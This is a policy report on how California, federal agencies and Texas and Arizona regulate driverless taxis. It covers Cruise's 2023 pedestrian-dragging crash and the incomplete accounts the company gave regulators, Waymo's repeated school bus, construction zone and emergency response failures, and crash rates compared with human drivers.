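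Cruise received the first driverless pilot permit from the California Public Utilities Commission in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later. When the DMV suspends a company's driverless permit, the company's authority from the Commission to carry passengers without a driver lapses too, as the Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explained. If the DMV later lifts the suspension, the Commission can still impose its own.

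Cities issue neither permit. They can license ordinary taxis, but the Commission regulates charter-party carriers such as Cruise, and cities can make traffic rules only where the state Vehicle Code expressly allows it. San Francisco therefore could not refuse Cruise, cap its fleet or set a driving test. It could argue before the state agencies, challenge their decisions in court, and send its police and firefighters to incidents.

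San Francisco used the first of these options when Cruise asked to expand its operational design domain. A June draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) proposed approval on the ground that Cruise had satisfied the requirements of the existing program. The city asked the Commission to make the companies meet additional safety requirements before they expanded. In August 2023 the Commission authorized Cruise and its rival Waymo to operate driverless vehicles in the city, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

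When the DMV suspended Cruise that October, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) applauded the decision and again called on the Commission to reverse the expansion. The suspension applied only to Cruise, so it did not give the city the reversal it wanted. Companies reported just over 672,000 driverless miles to the Commission for June to August 2023 and more than a million for September to November, even though Cruise was off the road for over a third of the later period.

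### The crash

The most detailed account of the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Its analysis is the appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version has many redactions, but the analysis reconstructs the crash to within fractions of a second.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When it turned green, both cars drove forward. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane, and paused in the Nissan's. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

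| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car is traveling at about 18 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The ADS begins to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 19 mph. |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The car stops, for less than a tenth of a second. |
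| +1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| +5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet farther on. |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But the Cruise car then dragged her, and Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

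The car drove on because the ADS misidentified where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The system therefore classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the system from registering this.

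The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The car stopped because its automated driving system treated this mismatch as a vehicle fault, not because it had located the pedestrian.

### What Cruise showed each agency

Cruise's director of systems integrity concluded from the car's data that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues in an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play the video at each meeting and answer any questions.

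Before its 10:30 a.m. meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved before and after the impact. A Cruise lawyer preparing for the meeting had called the movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly." During the meeting, the video kept freezing or blacking out because of a poor internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later, it filed a crash report under the Standing General Order, which requires "post-crash details," but left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report later said he hadn't known about the dragging.

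At 11:30 a.m. Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to the department ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which version was played. No one from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

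A Cruise employee called the Commission about an hour later. In a sworn declaration released by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst who took the call said the employee described the car as stopping immediately and did not offer her any video. He maintains that he did offer it, and some internal messages from before the dispute support his account.

Cruise gave the clearest account of the crash to San Francisco's transportation agency, police and fire department, none of which could suspend a permit. At 3:30 p.m. it played them the full video without technical trouble. When officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes.

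The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked Cruise for the video on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the department a different recording, without the camera angles that best captured the movement. A DMV official objected that it was not the video they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day. The Commission had requested video on October 5 and received it on October 19, the deadline it had set.

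Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead its regulators. That conclusion warrants caution. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise also later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

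The firm's one good argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. That is a weaker defense of the written reports, because Cruise left the dragging out of its ten-day report too. It added the dragging to its Standing General Order reports only on November 3, after General Motors had pressed for its inclusion and a day after Cruise described it in the recall report.

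### The state and federal response

| Date | Days after crash | Action | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2023 | 14 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | Safety Act power to investigate defects | Cars stay in service |
| October 24, 2023 | 22 | DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits | State rules on unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation | Driverless operation in California ends at once |
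| November 2, 2023 | 31 | Cruise files a recall of 950 units with NHTSA | Safety Act recall provisions | Cruise must update the software |
| December 1, 2023 | 60 | Commission orders Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions | Rule against misleading the Commission; state utilities law | $112,500 penalty, approved June 20, 2024 |
| September 26, 2024 | 360 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order | Standing General Order | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
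| November 2024 | About 400 | Federal prosecutors charge Cruise and defer prosecution | Criminal law on false records | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement |

NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation, which only gathers evidence, so the DMV's suspension was the first action to take cars off the road. The DMV said that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would then have had to hold within 21 days. The suspension applied in the meantime, and police could impound any car that Cruise operated in violation of it.

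The suspension had no set end date. Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and say why it had not shared complete data at first. The company could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*.

The order also led Cruise to pause driverless operations outside California. On October 3, its engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case," meaning an extremely rare event. By October 27, three days after the suspension, Cruise had paused driverless operations in every market. It told NHTSA that it did so to rebuild public trust, not because of any new incident.

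The later actions dealt with what Cruise had told its regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission's rule against misleading it does not require intent, so the Commission could penalize an omission without showing that Cruise planned to deceive it. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. In a later ruling, the Commission asked why the penalty should not be $112,500, the $7,500 daily maximum multiplied by the 15 days during which it lacked the full facts. Chiem (2024), in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, reported that Cruise paid that amount and agreed to give the Commission more data on collisions.

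NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on where its cars operated, its software updates, its traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. NHTSA later demanded similar information from Zoox as a condition of Zoox's exemption, but it had to negotiate Cruise's terms in a settlement almost a year after the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business less than three months after the settlement, which left NHTSA little to supervise.

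Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise entered into a deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

### Was the problem power or candor?

California's permits arguably gave the state a power that the federal government lacked. NHTSA had the full video ten days before the DMV did and opened its investigation eight days before the DMV acted, yet Cruise's cars kept running until the DMV stopped them. NHTSA could press for a recall, but it had issued no permit that it could suspend while it investigated.

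The California DMV could not stop Cruise from operating in Arizona or Texas, where the company chose to pause its service. The recall covered all 950 units regardless of location, and Cruise had to install the new software before it resumed driverless service.

Cruise did not argue in court that the suspension amounted to a state vehicle standard. The Safety Act's express preemption clause would have been little help, because no federal standard covered how an automated driving system should behave after a collision.

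A second reading is that Cruise's real failure was its lack of candor, which any regulator with the data could have caught. City officials easily noticed the second movement once they saw the video play properly, and NHTSA found it in the file Cruise had sent. The financial penalties also fit this reading, since the total of a little over $2.1 million was entirely for what Cruise reported or left out, not for the dragging itself.

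The DMV's finding that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe did not depend on the company's misrepresentation. Even if Cruise had been fully candid, its cars could still mistake a person under the front bumper for a side collision. It is harder to say whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise on that ground alone. The DMV wrote cautiously in its order that the vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian, and DMV and Highway Patrol officials were plainly angry at what they saw as deception. If Cruise had explained everything on October 3, it might have negotiated a shorter pause while it fixed the software.

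The first reading seems stronger on who could stop the cars, because NHTSA had the data and the cars stayed on the road. The second helps explain why the DMV took 22 days, since the power to suspend is of little use to an agency that doesn't know what happened.

California's reporting rules contributed to the delay. The DMV had a crash form for automated vehicles that included a written narrative, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars under a testing permit. The car in the crash was operating under a deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form. On that reading, a company had to give the DMV a fuller report when a test car crashed than when a car already carrying the public did. NHTSA was entitled to a written account within a day, but it could not suspend a permit.

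### The 2026 rules

California has since revised its regulations. The DMV published its last changes to the draft for comment between January 21 and February 5, 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The final rules were approved on April 28, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They cover passenger cars and, for the first time, heavy vehicles.

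Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," since there is no driver to ticket. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours of receiving it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The notice might not have made much difference in the Cruise case. San Francisco police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations, and it isn't obvious which traffic law the Cruise car broke when it tried to pull over. The DMV's new power to send a manufacturer a "Preliminary Information Notice," a formal demand for information, is more relevant to that crash. In 2023 the DMV asked Cruise for the video by letter, and Cruise's staff debated whether and when to hand it over. Covington also describes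 new reporting duties during deployment and after incidents, which should narrow the gap left by Cruise's reading of the crash form.

The emergency-response provisions also took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Manufacturers must tell first responders how to deal with a car at an emergency or a traffic stop, including how to remove it from the road, and must support their training. At the Cruise crash, rescuers had to tell a remote operator several times to keep the car still while the pedestrian was trapped beneath it.

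The new rules give cities a larger role in enforcement but no power to issue their own permits. A San Francisco police officer can now formally report a robotaxi's driving to its manufacturer, but only the DMV or the Public Utilities Commission can suspend the company's permission to operate.

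## Waymo at scale: who acted when its cars failed

California approved driverless service in San Francisco by Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, in the same month. Cruise has since closed, and Waymo has grown to several times Cruise's size. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that September. The forecasting company FutureSearch reported that a spokesperson said in November that the service provided more than half a million trips a week. FutureSearch also reported 6 million driverless miles a week.

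Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles.

The Cruise case concerned one crash and what the company told officials about it. Waymo's cars have a low overall crash rate, but they have repeated certain mistakes, sometimes after the company said it had fixed them.

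### School buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and to stay stopped until it finishes. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traced the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, so it sometimes treated a Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus. It then moved the car on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

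On September 22, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October in response to a media report about it, as the agency recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo's engineers identified the fault the same month, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between November 5 and 17.

The Austin Independent School District documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. At least five came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. On November 20 the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district's letter said the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required," according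 to All Global News. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused, and reported another violation on December 1.

Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to, but did not order it to stop (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA sent a formal demand for information on December 3. The deadline for answers was January 20, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

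Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. Every car had the new software by then, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned them all. The filing did put Waymo's account of the defect on the public record, including its report of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it gave NHTSA a stated remedy to hold the company to.

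The violations continued after Waymo's November fix. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix had corrected an error in how the software decided to leave a stopped bus, but a remote agent's wrong answer could still cause the car to leave.

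By then the district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), which reported that the NTSB had opened an investigation. The NTSB later added a violation from March 25, Audacy reported. It can recommend changes but can't compel them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem.

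NHTSA took up the same question in November 2026, when it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will look for the causes of those later incidents and has not yet made a finding.

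Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but schools closed for the summer during that period. A car can also pass a bus illegally without a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known case in September 2025.

The school district found the pattern and asked for a narrow remedy but could not impose one. NHTSA had more power, but after the fix it took almost a year to start investigating whether the fix had worked. In the meantime, Waymo decided when its cars would drive near school buses.

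### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's next serious problem began on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo responded differently this time, restricting freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates.

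Those measures did not prevent the next failure. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better information about planned closures helps cars avoid closed ramps, but it does not ensure that they respond properly to cones in the next lane.

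Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The company said in a statement carried by The American Bazaar (2026) that it had notified state and federal regulators itself. The recall covered nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

New software reached all the affected cars by June 29. It recognizes construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows a car that may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff can do more to help a car that enters a construction zone.

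Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) dates the return to the end of July, with rider access returning gradually. The updated recall report, from July 2, lists no event after May 18, but this is weak evidence that the fix worked because Waymo did so little freeway driving between those dates.

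The pause cost Waymo revenue. Hubbard calculates that its weekly rides in California averaged about 9 percent lower in July and August than in June, and he links the drop to the loss of freeways. A company willing to give up revenue to address a hazard needs less outside pressure, but Waymo had refused a similar pause in Austin six months earlier. No regulator ordered a pause in either case.

A recall in May 2026 followed the same course as the freeway case. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a flooded lane might slow down but still drive into the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, before it filed the recall. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the filing.

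In all these cases Waymo could act within days because it owns the fleet, controls the software and can change the operational design domain remotely. A conventional carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to take their cars to a dealer. The recall system is built for that situation, so it does little to speed up Waymo's fixes.

### Stalled cars and emergency crews

On December 20, 2025, a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The outage caused so many requests at once that answers came late. The company said it would give its cars more information about power failures so they could proceed more decisively. The California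 Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the incident.

Remote assistance that works on an ordinary day can fail when hundreds of cars need it at once. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, almost five per thousand miles. That is about 1,760 a day, spread over many hours and several cities, so staffing for the average would not prepare the company for a blackout.

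On July 4, 2026, many Waymos again sat idle on San Francisco streets during heavy traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The city still had to deal with groups of stationary robotaxis more than six months after the outage. The incident doesn't show whether the fix for outages works, because heavy traffic is a different problem from dark signals.

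In early March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. San Francisco officials have cited other cases in which automated vehicles drove through crime scenes or obstructed fire crews and paramedics.

Nobody has a reliable national count of such incidents. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, and blocking an ambulance without touching anything doesn't count as one. The delay may harm a patient, but that harm will not appear in the company's federal crash reports or safety statistics.

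In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called on developers to fix the problems that led their cars to interfere with first responders, and said the agency would meet with them in the following weeks. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that Claims Journal republished, that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive these cars away. Morrison said he wanted to establish that the interference was unacceptable. He was using persuasion, but NHTSA could also open a defect investigation if it concluded that the behavior created an unreasonable safety risk.

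The same month Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies just south of San Francisco, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill has three main parts, according to ABC7 San Francisco:

- Companies would have to give first responders standardized emergency protocols.
- A 24-hour hotline would connect emergency personnel with the companies.
- Public officials could use "digital geofencing" to keep automated vehicles out of active emergency zones and other hazardous areas.

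San Francisco's mayor and fire chief supported the bill, and so did Waymo. The fire chief said the city already used many of these practices, and California's revised rules require some of them. The bill would therefore mainly benefit places that have neither San Francisco's experience nor California's rules.

Geofencing should help at a fire that lasts for hours, because officials have time to draw the boundary and cars can route around it. It would be less help to the first ambulance to arrive. The car in Austin blocked the road for about two minutes, and in that time a responder would have to call a hotline, reach someone, identify the car and get it to move. In such cases the car has to recognize the ambulance and get out of its way without human help.

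An earlier bill from Mullin would address the missing count by requiring companies to collect and release more safety data, including reports of vehicles that stop suddenly or block emergency responders. The bill may be more useful to regulators than the hotline, because without such reports NHTSA can't tell whether its July appeal had any effect.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest body of crash evidence on robotaxis. Its figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares that estimate with its own crash count.

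Waymo's crash data come from the reports it files under the Standing General Order, while the human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven, restricted to passenger vehicles on the kinds of surface streets that Waymo uses. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because driving downtown is riskier per mile than driving in a quiet suburb. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32 percent that people never report to the police. Waymo researchers have published these methods in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

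The table covers three broad outcomes and three types of injury crash. The counts are taken or derived from Waymo's published figures. The intervals were recalculated with an exact Poisson method, a standard way to measure uncertainty in counts of rare events. They don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
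|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle to rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

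These counts include crashes regardless of fault. That probably explains why the reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, since careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind than to prevent hitting others.

The differences are too large to be chance, but how accurate they are depends on the human benchmark, which varies a great deal. Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the estimated reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in traffic, and some may come from how each city's police record crashes.

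The comparison is also with the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones. It measures whether robotaxis are safer than the traffic they join, but a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. The benchmark covers surface streets, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways, where the construction-zone failures occurred.

Nearly 48 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, while a conventional car always has at least a driver. This could account for part of the reduction in injury crashes, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars injured so few pedestrians.

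The empty miles also matter when comparing trips. At that share, a Waymo drives about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. Multiplying its overall rate by 1.9 gives roughly 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, against the human benchmark of 3.77, so the reduction falls from 82 to about 66 percent. Waymo still does well on this test, which is harsh because taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares.

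There is less outside analysis, and most of it relies on data that Waymo supplies. Hubbard used reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, which count any contact, however minor. They show 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although the cars drove 18 percent more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters. These figures are useful evidence of a trend, but they do not compare Waymo with human drivers. Research with the reinsurer Swiss Re does, although Waymo took part in it. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objections that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge from the miles driven so far.

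### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Human driving in the United States has caused close to 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in recent years. At that rate, a fleet would cause three deaths, on average, in 250 million miles, and would have about a 5 percent chance of causing none. A company therefore needs about 250 million miles without a death before it can claim, with 95 percent confidence, to have a lower death rate than human drivers. If one death occurs, it needs about 395 million miles in total.

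Waymo's 271 million miles are just past the first of those thresholds. But the company reports deaths and serious injuries as one category, so the three crashes in that category might include fatal ones. The 95 percent reduction is good evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it does not measure deaths separately.

The distance needed to show that the cars reduce deaths depends heavily on how much safer they are. If they cut deaths by 80 percent, about as much as they seem to cut injury crashes, 525 million miles would give a better than 80 percent chance of showing an improvement. Waymo should reach that distance in 2027 at its present pace. If they cut deaths by only 20 percent, the same kind of test would take about 12 billion miles, or nearly 40 years at 6 million miles a week.

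These figures would change with a local benchmark, since the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. They also depend on the fleet's safety staying constant, but Waymo changes its software often. A release can improve the cars or, as in August 2025, introduce a new mistake, so miles driven under older software are only partial evidence about the cars now on the road.

Waymo (2026) called its data "unequivocal." That is fair for the evidence on injury crashes in the five cities, even after allowing generously for the problems with the benchmark. It is too strong for the evidence on deaths, and it doesn't apply to behavior that rarely ends in a crash.

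### Low crash rates and repeated failures

The school district in Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes by late November 2025, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. None caused a collision. If each of the 25 had injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 208, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82 to 80 percent. The average would hardly have changed because ordinary crashes at intersections and in queues of traffic make up most of the total.

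An average over all driving is therefore a poor way to find a fault in one situation. The better measure for school buses is how often a Waymo passes illegally per bus it encounters, compared with how often human drivers do. Human drivers are not a high standard here, since five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo did on January 12. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said he is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses. He may be right, but checking his claim requires a count of encounters as well as violations.

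Even if Waymo's rate is lower, its failures follow a different pattern. Human drivers who pass school buses make separate mistakes, and ticketing one doesn't change how the others drive. Robotaxis share software, so the same error can appear in several cities within weeks, or in seven cars in a single day. The shared software also makes the error easier to correct, if the company has found its real cause. This pattern is a reason to investigate a cluster of similar incidents before anyone is hurt, rather than wait for the crash rate to rise.

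The low crash rate gives regulators a reason not to take the whole fleet off the road. In Austin, Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.25. If human drivers replaced Waymo mile for mile, the city could expect about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles. Meeting the school district's demand would also lead to some of those crashes, since it covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours.

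The repeated failures support limiting where, when or in what conditions Waymo's cars drive. Waymo could have avoided streets with active school bus stops and kept driving elsewhere. That would have restricted service less than the pause the district demanded, and the company had already shown with freeways and floods that it could impose such limits on itself. The response in Austin was weak because the district had no authority to require a limit, and the federal agency with authority over defects only asked whether Waymo would agree.

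California is better placed to impose a narrow restriction, because it controls Waymo's permits. A federal standard on driving competence, which NHTSA is only beginning to develop, could include a mandatory school bus test for every system. But the test would have to cover the remote staff as well as the software, because a car that stops correctly on a test track can still drive past a stopped school bus in Austin if a remote worker in Michigan gives it the wrong answer.

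In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and the Santa Monica Daily Press reported that the student had minor injuries. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on January 28, and is examining whether the car used enough caution so close to a school. A human driver might have hit the child too, perhaps at a higher speed. That comparison matters for judging Waymo's overall safety, but NHTSA can still find that the car should have been going slower.

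NHTSA's 2026 investigation of Avride concerns more basic skills, such as changing lanes and avoiding stationary objects. A car uses these skills on almost every trip, so a weakness in them should show up in the average crash rate as well as in individual incidents. NHTSA's investigations of Waymo mostly concern uncommon situations, and the fleet's ordinary driving looks good.

The agency uses the same kind of investigation for both companies but has different evidence about each. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. Without mileage, Avride's crash reports cannot show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

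## Texas, Arizona and New York: three state answers

Texas bars local governments from regulating driverless cars, so the Austin school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road around school hours but could not order it to. Arizona has a similar ban. New York City issues its own permits, but only for tests, because New York State requires a licensed driver in the seat.

### Texas: from open roads to state authorization

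Texas first authorized driverless cars in June 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*. The cars had to be insured, carry a recording device and be able to obey traffic law, but the company running them did not need the state's permission. Neither cities nor state agencies could add rules. In 2021 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3026* explicitly stated that this arrangement covered commercial use.

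*S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in May 2025, now requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. A driverless car in private use still needs no authorization.

To apply, the company or the manufacturer must state in writing that each car can obey Texas traffic law, has an ADS that complies with federal law, and can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach a fleet specialist, check whether the ADS is engaged, and tow the car. The Texas DMV must approve any application that meets these requirements, and the authorization does not expire.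 The statute does not require crash records, mileage or test results. Texas therefore relies on companies' statements about how their cars drive, much as NHTSA relies on manufacturers' statements about equipment.

When the automated driving system is engaged, it is legally the operator and needs no license. Any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the authorization, or to the owner if the car operates without authorization.

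The Texas DMV can act against an authorized car that is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public, which means its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. Before suspending the authorization, the department must send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable period for correction. If the company does not fix the problem and certify the fix, the department issues a decision. The company then has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten more to complete it. The suspension takes effect only after that. If the company requests a further hearing and does not get one within 60 days of the suspension, the authorization is reinstated automatically.

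Yet the department may suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, which seems backwards. California's suspension of Cruise took effect immediately, but in Texas the review alone could take 20 days, and it would start only after the correction period ended.

The new law lets the state restrict a car's operation instead of suspending it. The Texas DMV could, for example, keep Waymo's cars off streets with active school bus stops. This power came too late for the dispute in Austin, because the department began enforcement and opened a public complaint process only in late May 2026, as it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Even if the power had been available earlier, it might not have been enough, because none of the early violations caused a collision and the department would have had to show that serious injury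 was likely. But the company must correct the problem as well as certify that it has, and Waymo's cars kept passing buses after its November fix.

### Arizona: two documents

Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company may run cars without drivers once it has submitted two documents. The first is a plan for dealing with police, which must follow a protocol that the state's Department of Public Safety issued in 2018. The second is a statement to the Arizona Department of Transportation acknowledging much the same points that Texas requires. The statute does not require the state to approve either document. If a company fails to file, the transportation department can immediately order it to stop.

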